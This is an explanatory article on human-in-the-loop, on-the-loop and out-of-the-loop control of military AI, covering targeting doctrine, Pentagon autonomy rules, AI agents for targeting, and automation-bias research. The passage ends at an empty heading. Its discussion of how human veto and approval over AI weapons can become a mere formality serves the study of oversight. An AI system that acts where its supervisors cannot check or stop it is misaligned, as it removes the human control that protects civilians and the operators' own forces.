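# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control of military AI and the risk of losing control

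## How an attack is decided and where AI enters

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control are two ways of keeping people in charge of military systems that use artificial intelligence (AI). With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves the target. With a human on the loop, the system picks and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in once the attack has begun. These terms describe the moment of attack. By then, politicians, commanders, lawyers and intelligence analysts have already decided much of what a weapon may hit, and they now use AI in that work too.

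One worry is that commanders will lose control of machines and no longer be able to set the machines' goals or call them back. Another is that they will lose control of soldiers, as has sometimes happened throughout military history.

### The steps of an attack

A president, prime minister or cabinet first decides that the armed forces may fight, against whom and for what purpose, then gives the task to a senior commander. In the United States this officer is called the joint force commander because the forces come from several services. The commander sets and ranks objectives and specifies which decisions subordinates may make themselves.

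Much of the deciding then happens during planning, days before anyone fires. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual of US targeting doctrine, describes the process. Analysts study some part of the enemy's war effort, such as the fuel supply, work out which depots or pumping stations it depends on, and nominate those as targets. Specialists calculate which weapon would do the required damage to each one and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. The joint force commander approves the list, with or without changes, or rejects it, and orders go out to the units. The military calls this deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting deals with targets identified too late for the plan, and the staff may have only minutes to do it.

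Suppose a surveillance drone's camera picks up a truck that could be a mobile missile launcher. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six steps for dealing with such a target: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It notes that the sequence is colloquially called the "kill chain".

Sensor operators and intelligence analysts take the early steps. They find the truck, meaning they notice it and judge that it deserves a closer look. They fix it by turning more sensors on it until they have positively identified it, know its exact position and can estimate how long it will stay within reach. Then they track it. If they lose it behind a hill, they have to fix or even find it again.

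The decision is made in the step that doctrine confusingly calls "target". Staff in an operations centre check whether the no-strike list, their orders and the law of war allow an attack on the truck. They estimate the collateral damage, see which aircraft are near enough and suitably armed, and present options to whoever has the authority to approve a strike. This can be the longest of the six steps because there are so many requirements to satisfy. In the engage step, the order goes to a pilot, drone operator or gun crew, the people involved confirm once more that the truck is hostile, and somebody fires. Analysts then assess the result and may recommend a second strike.

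The rank of the person who approves an attack varies widely. Air Force doctrine favours giving the authority to whichever command post has the best information. A joint force commander may delegate it to the air commander, who may pass it to the officer running the operations centre. It can even be delegated to an aircrew, along with conditions the crew must confirm are met before releasing a weapon. For some sensitive targets, such as those where a strike would have political repercussions, approval may have to come from above the joint force commander.

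An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may be able to complete all of these steps alone. In 2018, the Joint Chiefs of Staff foresaw "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process" for such cases. They had human crews in mind, so the wish to shorten the process predates the current wave of military AI.

### Rules, intent and law

Commanders cannot be present at every strike, so they control most of them through orders given in advance. These orders include the rules of engagement, which set out when, where and against whom military personnel may use force. The rules reflect national policy and the needs of the mission as well as the law, so they are often stricter than the law alone. For instance, a government may forbid an attack on a lawful target because it would offend an ally. Lawyers and operators draft the rules together, and the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020),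 written for US military lawyers, recommends that each group learn something about the other's work.

Few of the troops who fire read the full rules of engagement. They get a much shorter version, often on a pocket-sized card. Under these shortened rules, an American infantryman in Afghanistan could fire at someone who attacked him or showed hostile intent, but had to positively identify any other target first. The rules never remove the right of self-defence, and they do not tell soldiers how to carry out a mission.

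The other instrument is the commander's intent, a statement of what an operation should achieve and why. Unlike the rules, which restrict subordinates, it lets them depart from the plan when the plan no longer fits. The Lightning Press, a commercial publisher that draws on US Army doctrine, gives the usual reasons: the enemy does something unexpected, a route becomes impassable, supplies run down faster than planned, and the junior leader on the spot often understands the situation better than headquarters does. The U.S. Air Force also expects future enemies to jam or cut its communications, and wants its people to be able to carry on from the commander's intent when they can't reach anyone above them. Intent also covers how much risk is acceptable, which the Joint Chiefs want the commander to make clear beforehand for situations where there is little time to consult.

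Both are subject to the law of war, and three of its duties matter here. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets them out in treaty form. Countries that never ratified it, including the United States, accept the basic principles as binding custom.

- **Distinction.** Attackers must tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at the former. Civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting.
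- **Proportionality.** Even against a military target, commanders may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions in attack.** Those who plan and carry out an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm down, and must warn civilians where circumstances permit. They must also call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

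Lists and calculation help with some of these legal duties more than others. A no-strike list helps with distinction, and software can estimate how far a blast will reach. Proportionality is harder because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. Under US doctrine, the collateral damage estimate informs the commander's judgment of proportionality and a military lawyer advises on it, but the commander decides. That judgment depends on what the commander could reasonably expect at the time, regardless of what the bomb then does. The duty to call off an attack requires somebody who is still watching and can still intervene. In its guide for military planners, the International Committee of the Red Cross includes legal questions from the first analysis of a mission.

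### Three places where AI enters

AI has entered this chain as decision-support software, autonomous weapons and general-purpose agents that do staff work. People often discuss the three as one thing, which muddles their arguments.

A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans but does not fire weapons itself. A current example is Agent Network, which the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) launched in June 2026. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the software continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds. It builds on work by Palantir, the company behind the military's Maven targeting system, and its first users are the US commands for Europe, the Pacific and Latin America.

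The department insists that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Its January 2026 strategy described the project more broadly, as agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (Department of War, 2026). The two descriptions are compatible, since software can assist during a strike without ordering it. Still, a commander who chooses among options that software has picked is in a different position from one whose own staff has argued over them. In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, Tucker (2026) reported continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents.

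The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated by a person, can select and engage targets without further human intervention (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). A weapon can meet this definition without modern AI. Israel's Harpy, a drone that homes in on enemy radar, dates from the late 1980s. The example most often cited from a current war is Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition, which is a drone that waits in the air for a target and then crashes into it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that Russia has used the Lancet widely in Ukraine and that it reportedly has AI-based autonomous targeting. The autonomous targeting is only reported, and wide use of the drone does not show that its autonomous mode is widely used, because a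 loitering munition may switch between striking on a person's authority and striking on its own.

Sources seem to disagree about how many autonomous weapons exist, mostly because they define them differently. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that such systems were not yet in widespread development. A year earlier, Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote that AI-powered autonomous weapons were already in use around the world. They count any system in which AI contributes to a decision to use lethal force, even by advising, so their table lists Maven and the Israeli targeting system Lavender alongside armed drones. They include advisory systems because a model can misidentify a target, or grow less accurate over time, whether or not a person gives the final order. Two people can therefore quote very different numbers of autonomous weapons and both be right. The narrower definition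 is more useful for asking what a human supervisor can still do.

General-purpose AI agents are programs, built on large language models, that take a task in ordinary words and work through it in many steps, such as searching files, running other software and writing up what they find. Armed forces use them for the work that surrounds an attack. In March 2026 Google made a tool for building such agents available on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models. Within five weeks military and civilian staff had built more than 100,000 agents, for jobs from analysing images to drafting reports, according to an unnamed Pentagon source cited in Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* (2026). Many of those agents may have done little since, so the number of people using the platform is perhaps a better guide to its use. Graham (2026) reported in September that GenAI.mil had more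 than 2 million users in one week.

Some plans go well beyond report-writing. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that by October 2026 an Army Cyber Command task force had "mapped out" an entire team of AI agents, including network analysts, to defend military networks. The team was still some way from being fielded.

The three categories are defined by the job a system does, not by its technology. Agent Network consists of AI agents, but it counts as decision support because it produces options for commanders, including options for targets. The distinction also affects which rules apply. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons, number 3000.09, requires realistic testing and, for the systems it covers, a review by senior officials before development and again before fielding. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed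 platforms or systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover software that recommends a target, even when a strike follows within a minute, or an agent that drafts the plan. Other rules may still apply to them, and the Pentagon has promised testing and oversight for Agent Network.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across all the services. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Combatant commands direct operations, while the Army, Navy and other services ordinarily recruit, train and buy equipment. The new command would do some of both. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that it would have "service-like authorities" and that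 Hegseth drew the idea from Ukraine. In his view, the lesson there was more about building a system that adapts quickly than about any one type of drone. Hegseth also announced new career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare.

An interim team, Project Agincourt, has a year to prepare the command. Its leaders are Owen West, who took leave as head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) draws on a memo that Vincent obtained and the two men issued on 30 November. The memo sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a four-star commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations. A new combatant command needs legislation from Congress. If none comes, West and Strasiser wrote, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities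 as necessary". They describe the mission as building unmanned forces quickly, adapting them in use and fighting more cheaply than the enemy, without specifying who will approve those forces' attacks.

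## Human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

An unmanned force can attack with a person's approval (in the loop), under a person's supervision (on the loop), or with neither (out of the loop). The terms come from engineering, where a control loop is a cycle in which a controller repeatedly measures something and acts on it. In 1965 M. J. Pedelty, reviewing artificial intelligence for NASA, divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces the phrase from there to the statements of generals and intelligence officials.

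The usual definitions for weapons come from *Losing Humanity*, a November 2012 Human Rights Watch report that argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. That same month, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which sorts weapons in much the same way but uses different names. The table compares the two sets of terms, taking the department's from the current version of the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Each column describes one engagement, meaning a single use of force against a target or group of targets.

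| | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category in the directive | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous, with no supervision |
| Who selects the target | An operator | The system | The system |
| Who starts the attack | An operator, by approving the target | The system, after someone has activated it | The system, after someone has activated it |
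| Who can stop it | The operator, by withholding approval; after launch, only if the weapon allows it | The supervising operator, if there is time | Nobody, once the attack has begun |
| What happens if nobody acts | No attack | The attack goes ahead | The attack goes ahead |

The most important difference is in the bottom row of the table. If the operator faints, a gun with a human on the loop still fires, while a gun with a human in the loop does not. In this respect supervised weapons are more like unsupervised ones than like weapons that wait for approval, and the directive classes them as a kind of autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service matches the terms as the table does, but other writers do not. *Warfare* (2026), an introductory entry on lethal autonomous weapons, applies "semi-autonomous" to weapons with a human on the loop, so readers need to check which arrangement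 a writer means by the word.

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon can find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide itself to the target. The only decision the operator has to keep is the choice of an individual target or a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. A drone sent to attack a particular column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, while the same drone sent to destroy any tank of a given type that it comes across is autonomous.

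The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser standard that does not oblige US forces to keep a human in the loop. Even specialists get this wrong. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on drone defences at the Pentagon, told reporters that existing policy required a person to authorise each engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrects him. The only firm US commitment to keep a human in the loop is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised one for every action critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

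### What counts as the loop

*What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card for British defence project teams, uses the AMRAAM as its test case. Fighter pilots have carried this medium-range air-to-air missile since 1991. The pilot detects an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and launches the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of sky, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and works out how to hit it. A person is in the loop if the loop is defined as the decision to launch, but not if it is defined as the missile's final approach.

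DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, uses the example of a car to show that the same person can be in the loop of one task and on the loop of another. A driver who turns on adaptive cruise control, steers and later turns it off is in the loop of driving, but only monitors the distance to the car ahead and so is on the loop for that task. The same ambiguity arises with the US Air Force's planned "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that takes direction from a crewed fighter. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, compared the pilot's role to calling plays in football. One could describe the pilot as in the loop of the mission or on the loop of each shot. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, would classify a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

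The loop can be defined more broadly still. A cabinet that authorises a bombing campaign is in the loop of that campaign, regardless of how the bombs operate. An official who promises a human in the loop therefore promises very little unless they specify which decision the loop covers. The British card adds further positions (over, beside and after the loop) and notes that a person's involvement can change during an operation, but the extra terms do not help much unless the speaker also names the decision.

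DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to drop these terms, partly because they set no threshold of quality. He is right that they don't, since an operator who studies every target and one who approves everything unread are both in the loop. But for a single engagement, the terms do specify who must act for force to be used and who must act to stop it, which broader standards such as "appropriate judgment" do not. It seems better to keep the terms and always say which engagement they describe.

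The terms also describe a mode of operation more than a piece of equipment. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, because the aircraft can carry out a whole mission on their own. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still decide whether to engage each target, which puts the operator in the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius to support a wider charge that armed forces now field some weapons as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", even though the weapons can act on their own.

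The wording of the directive leaves room for this. It defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is intended to do. A drone that can select its own targets meets both definitions if the force using it intends it to strike only targets chosen by an operator. The semi-autonomous label is fairly secure if engineers would have to rewrite and retest the software to change modes, but it describes little more than current policy if a commander could do so with a menu setting. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify weapons outside their approved category without specific approval, so a US commander could not lawfully change the setting without it. However, that rule restricts people rather than the drone itself, so an enemy or an inspector could not see the restriction by looking at the drone.

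### Defences that fire by themselves

Air and missile defences are the oldest working examples of a human on the loop. Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm Gatling gun, is the last defence of many warships against incoming missiles. In automatic mode, its radar searches the sky and its computer checks the speed and heading of each object detected to determine whether it threatens the ship. The gun then aims, fires, tracks its own bullets by radar to correct its aim, and moves on to the next target. The crew choose the mode and can order the gun to hold fire. In manual mode, the computer does the same work, but an operator has to fire.

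Aegis, the combat system of US Navy cruisers and destroyers, connects a much longer-ranged radar to several kinds of missile. Its crew load rules in advance that define a threat by characteristics such as speed, altitude, range and identity. They can set the system to require a person to order each launch, or to launch at any track that fits the rules unless someone stops it. Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system, has a similar pair of settings. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends an engagement and the operator orders it. In automatic mode, the computer launches unless the operator intervenes. Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen by mistake in Iraq in 2003. We cannot tell from a mode's name how much the crew actually decided.

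Operators can thus switch all three systems between in-the-loop and on-the-loop control. Formally, none is out of the loop in automatic mode, because a person is watching. *Warfare* nonetheless lists Phalanx among out-of-the-loop weapons, along with Israel's Iron Dome, on the grounds that people cannot monitor and react at anything near the machine's speed. Aegis is a less clear case, because its crew may have minutes to recheck a distant aircraft but only seconds to recheck a missile skimming the waves.

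Arithmetic helps here. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 20 km away, flying straight at the ship at 700 metres per second. It will arrive in 20,000 ÷ 700, or about 29 seconds. If interception takes 8 seconds, the defence must launch by the time the missile is 5.6 km away, which leaves a little under 21 seconds. This is the veto window, the time in which a person can still prevent the launch. If the supervisor needs 5 seconds to check that a track really is a missile and not, say, a friendly aircraft, then there is time to check four tracks. In general,

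number of tracks checked = (distance ÷ speed − interception time) ÷ time per check, rounded down.

Now suppose ten missiles appear at once. The supervisor checks four, and the system engages the other six before anyone has looked at them. The supervisor is in effect out of the loop for those six, although the control room, staffing and official category have not changed.

Small changes in the numbers greatly change the result. Detection at 40 km would allow nine checks. Missiles twice as fast, detected at the original 20 km, would allow only one. A second supervisor with a separate screen would bring the total to eight. Cutting each check to 2 seconds would allow all ten tracks to be checked, though a person may not be able to establish much in that time. The calculation is also optimistic, since it assumes that the radar classifies each track instantly and that the supervisor never hesitates.

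The supervisor can no longer tell one track from another, but still has two cruder options. Treating the ten tracks as a single raid and judging it once is quick, but would miss a friendly aircraft among the missiles. Ordering the whole system to hold fire would protect that aircraft but leave the ship undefended.

The directive requires that the operator of an operator-supervised weapon be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A stop button that works only after the interceptor has hit the wrong aircraft fails that test. *Losing Humanity* had already counted as fully autonomous any weapon whose supervisor had so limited a role as to be effectively out of the loop. But requiring a person to approve every shot would not protect the ship either, because nobody would fire at the six missiles whose tracks there was no time to check.

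### Missiles, drones and target lists

The directive counts a fire-and-forget missile as semi-autonomous, even though it cannot be called back, because an operator selected the target. Some of these missiles lock on to a target only after launch. For them, the directive relies on the crew's procedures to make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. If a different aircraft has strayed into view, the missile may hit it. A human in the loop therefore guarantees that somebody chose a target, but not that the weapon will hit that target or that anyone can call it back after launch.

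A loitering munition that loses its radio link is harder to classify, because its category depends on what its software does next. If it breaks off the attack, the person is still in the loop. If it carries on towards a target that the operator had already selected, it is behaving like a fire-and-forget missile. The Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, can do this, and so could the quadcopters that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, whose operators picked the final target groups on their screens. If the munition starts looking for a target by itself, nobody is in the loop or on it, because a supervisor's veto would have to travel over the lost link.

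The original directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required designers of semi-autonomous unmanned weapons to make sure that a weapon which lost communications would not select and attack new targets. The 2023 text has no such clause. A drone intended to select and attack new targets after losing communications would now presumably count as having an autonomous mode and need senior officials' approval. The change therefore does not simply legalise such drones, but it replaces a fixed design requirement with a decision about how to classify the weapon.

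Outside observers have difficulty telling whether a weapon selected its own targets or an operator chose them. A 2021 UN report described Libyan government forces using the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to the operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously. Its maker, STM, disputes this, and the missing link does not prove it, since an operator could have chosen the targets before launch. The evidence of autonomy is somewhat better for Russia's V2U, which Just Security describes as able to select and engage targets without any operator, including where radio control is impossible. That account rests on Ukrainian intelligence and other reports.

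A human's approval of a target can also become outdated while the weapon is on its way. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is then unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks in the area, because the commander approved a specific target group that no longer exists as a group. One could argue that the approval still holds if the drones can reliably recognise the same vehicles. If they can only recognise tanks in general, they are attacking a class of object, and the weapon has in effect changed category in flight. The directive does not specify how tightly bound a target group must be, and Just Security asks the Pentagon to clarify this.

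Finally, an officer who approves a list of targets drawn up by software is a human in the loop under the definitions, provided that the officer approves individual targets or specific groups. The weapon that then strikes them may be an ordinary guided bomb. The directive expressly allows a semi-autonomous weapon to point out possible targets to its operator. It also defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement", and in this example the software identified the targets and the officer agreed to them. Whether agreeing amounts to a decision depends on factors the label leaves out, such as how long the officer had, what other evidence was available and how often anyone removes a target from the list. Someone who instead approves a rule, such as "all vehicles that score above 80", approves a class of targets and is no longer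 in the loop for each target the rule produces.

### The case for each arrangement

A major advantage of keeping a human in the loop is that no attack happens if a radio is jammed, a computer crashes or the operator cannot make sense of the situation. Brian Burridge, a British air marshal whom DiNapoli quotes, based his case for this on proportionality. In his view, the law expects a person to make the final assessment, and that person must be able to "wrestle with ambiguity".

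Keeping a human in the loop takes time, people and radio links. A defender who needs approval for each shot will lose to a large enough salvo, so a requirement that protects the people being targeted can endanger those the weapon was supposed to protect. If an attacker needs approval for each drone, every drone must have its own operator and an unjammed link. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in 2024 that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

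Supervision is a compromise. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded the air defence of North America, told a Senate committee in 2020 that the military had to move from a human in the loop, or even a human who "is the loop", to a human on the loop, so that machines would do what they do well while people kept the decisions that require ethical judgment. The argument is strongest for missile defence, where the targets are objects, the threat is clear and hesitation may kill a crew. Even Human Rights Watch (2023), in a critical review of the revised directive, accepted that there may be a legitimate case for the directive's lighter rules on such systems.

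O'Shaughnessy's division of labour assumes that somebody can tell in time which decisions are the ethical ones. That can fail, as in the example of the ten missiles, where the track that most needed a second look may be the seventh. Supervision also works worst in the large, sudden attacks that justify it. It may work well for a slow drone searching a wide area, with a good link and one operator for every few aircraft.

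The military case for leaving people out of the loop is that weapons that don't need an operator keep working where the enemy has cut communications. The Congressional Research Service reports that US officials have also argued that automated targeting could strike more accurately and so harm fewer civilians. This second argument supports automation in general, including weapons that a person supervises, because supervision does not make a weapon's seeker less precise.

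Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that it can be ethically permissible to use weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch, which he calls off-the-loop systems. Many critics of such weapons demand "meaningful human control", the standard in UN talks that people must have enough understanding, time and power to govern a use of force. Wood accepts this standard but rejects the view of some critics that it requires control over each individual attack.

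He first argues that the reading would forbid anti-missile systems that few people object to, since these often leave no time for a person to intervene. It would also forbid anti-tank mines, long-range artillery and fire-and-forget missiles, because conditions at the target may change after the last moment of human control. If those weapons can be acceptable, control during the attack cannot be a general requirement.

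Wood argues that people can instead exercise control beforehand. His everyday example is an office thermostat, which cannot adjust for a sick colleague who will need a warmer room. The person who set it is still responsible for the temperature and for failing to think of the colleague. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. For Wood, people have to be in the policy loop, where they can choose the weapon's sensors and range, where and when it is used, and what counts as a target. An anti-tank weapon that confuses tanks with bulldozers should not be used near a building site, but it may be acceptable at night where no civilian drives heavy machinery. If the person who launches the weapon understands it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, it extends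 that person's will, much as a grenade does.

Wood claims only that lack of control is not a reason to reject all off-the-loop weapons. He says that he is not recommending them and that other moral or legal principles may rule out particular ones. He also assumes that states act in good faith and that operators are competent, and he excludes weapons that go on learning in the field.

Human Rights Watch has insisted that people should control individual attacks, not just overall operations. Wood answers that an "attack" in the law of war can be a larger concerted effort, so one human decision may cover many strikes. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that a system is under meaningful control only if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and they doubt that an autonomous weapon can adjust to the many morally relevant features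 of a battlefield. Wood replies that the law has never required weapons to respond to reasons, because it places that duty on the people who use them.

That reply is correct but incomplete, because those people also have a duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The grenade example hardly tests this duty, since the facts have only a few seconds to change. When a munition searches for an hour, a convoy of refugees may turn on to the road in that time, and nobody will be there to notice. Wood concedes that precautions must increase with the time and distance between release and impact. Taken far enough, this brings him close to his more moderate critics' view that off-the-loop weapons are tolerable when the search is short, the area is nearly empty of civilians and the targets are distinctive. His examples are mostly tanks, and they apply poorly to human targets because a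 soldier can surrender and the planner cannot know beforehand who will.

Wood's concept of control raises a further difficulty. He holds that someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun and is exercising it in a criminally negligent way. This is a sensible account of whom to blame, but it is less useful for preventing harm, and many who call for meaningful human control want it for both purposes.

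Wood is more critical of software that only gives advice. A planner who launches an off-the-loop weapon has to think through the whole engagement first, because there will be no chance to correct it later. An analyst who receives a recommendation starts from the software's framing of the question and may simply defer to it. Wood calls this "will-offloading" and thinks it can do at least as much damage as an autonomous weapon, even though a person makes every final choice. He grants that good design and training can prevent it. The contrast is also less sharp than he suggests, because a staff could defer to the same kind of software when choosing the search area and target types for an autonomous weapon.

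## When a human's approval or veto is a real decision

An officer who defers to targeting software approves a target without deciding much. One test of whether an approval is a real decision is whether the officer would have refused if the target had been wrong. If the officer would have approved a school as readily as a barracks, the approval adds nothing. Rejecting every tenth target at random would not help, because those refusals would not depend on the facts. The same test applies to a supervisor with a veto, who has to be able to tell which attacks to stop.

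Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

### What the person needs

To make a real decision, a reviewer needs time, independent information, an understanding of the system, and the authority to refuse without penalty. If any of these is missing, the approval can be a formality.

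Time is the easiest factor to measure. On a ship under missile attack, the missile's flight time limits how long a person has to decide. When analysts review a list of buildings, the limit usually comes from the pace commanders want. If a commander asks ten analysts to clear 500 targets in an eight-hour night, each analyst has a little under ten minutes per target, including opening the file. That schedule allows little more than a superficial review, even though nobody ordered one.

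Independent information means evidence that did not come from the software or the records it relies on. Suppose a program flags a building as a barracks because a database lists it as one. A reviewer who opens the same database entry will find the same label, even if it is wrong. Recent video of the building, a commercial map or a call to someone who knows the town could reveal the error.

The reviewer also has to understand what the output means. A score of 85 might mean that 85% of similar past targets proved correct, or only that this target ranks above one that scored 80. Reviewers who know that a program does badly in fog, or with farm vehicles, can focus on those cases. Confident wording makes such cases harder to spot. Schneider writes in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* that many AI agents are designed in ways that encourage users' confidence, and that they understate how uncertain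 their recommendations are.

Engineers can weaken a reviewer's judgment while trying to improve a system. In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2022) explains that developers rightly test a targeting system together with trained operators. If the operators keep rejecting correct recommendations, the developers change the display or the training until the operators accept them. Davidovic imagines testers who stop trusting a program whenever a legitimate target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't one. Once the developers remove the misleading detail from the screen, the testers rightly agree with the program more often. But if a real school bus is later next to a target, the operator will not see it.

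Not all such tuning is harmful, since a clearer display can also help people notice mistakes. Much depends on whether developers measure how often operators agree with the machine or how often operators reach the right answer, including in tests where the machine is deliberately made to give wrong answers.

A human has no real authority if their refusal has no effect, as when an analyst rejects a target and it simply goes to a colleague who approves it. Authority is also weakened, less obviously, when approval takes one click but refusal requires a written justification.

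Penalties for refusing are often informal. A reviewer who rejects many targets may look slow or timid. If a rejected target was a real missile launcher that later kills soldiers, everyone will know who rejected it, whereas an approved strike on the wrong house may not come to light for months. Fear of blame for civilian deaths can also lead reviewers to reject sound targets. Commanders can still hold reviewers to account for poor judgment, as long as reviewers are penalized no more for an honest refusal than for an honest approval.

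### Automation bias and its opposite

Even when all of these conditions hold, people may accept bad advice because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) considers this the chief danger when people and machines work together, and argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates "a false sense of security".

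People make an omission error when they miss a problem because a machine did not point it out, and a commission error when they follow a machine's wrong instruction. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had 80 students do a simulated flying task in which they watched gauges and responded to certain events. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the events, while those with it responded correctly to only 59% of the events it failed to announce. When the aid told them to do something that the gauges contradicted, they did it about 65% of the time, although the gauges were in plain view and the researchers had told them that the gauges were always reliable. Mosier's group had earlier found the same kinds of error among professional airline pilots,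 so experience alone does not prevent them.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports the largest experiment on a military task. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied how competent they said the adviser was. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and general trust in AI also affected the results.

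If the same curve holds in armed forces, a short introductory course could make operators worse by teaching them enough to trust the system but not enough to doubt it. Schneider similarly worries that young service members, who are new to combat, are less likely to challenge a complicated system's errors. She also describes a wargame in which players on the brink of nuclear war received a new cyber weapon with uncertain effects. Players who knew little about nuclear strategy were more inclined to use it. They may have overlooked the uncertainty because the weapon offered a way out of a terrible situation.

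Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested decisions to kill more directly in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, more than 500 people saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then had to recall how one of the images had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. The task was hard by design, and people unsure of their memory have some reason to listen to a second opinion, but the participants had no evidence that the robot's advice was reliable.

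The problem persists with large language models. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan could consult ChatGPT while diagnosing written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to judge its output critically. The researchers planted errors in half of the recommendations given to one group. That group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors whose recommendations had no planted errors.

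None of these experiments tested serving officers on a real targeting system. An officer has more training and more at stake than a student, but may also be tired, frightened and under orders to hurry. The experiments therefore show that the tendency is widespread, but not how often it occurs in an operations centre.

People also reject good advice. *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. People can also misread correct data. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but men in the control room reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain acted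 on that false information. The men seem to have misread the data under stress more than distrusted it.

More human intervention is therefore not always safer. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy tells to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from a carrier. The computer sets the right angle, and a pilot who adjusts it is more likely to crash. Operators need to match their trust to the machine's reliability at each task, which is difficult to teach if nobody has measured that reliability.

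### What different reviewers let through

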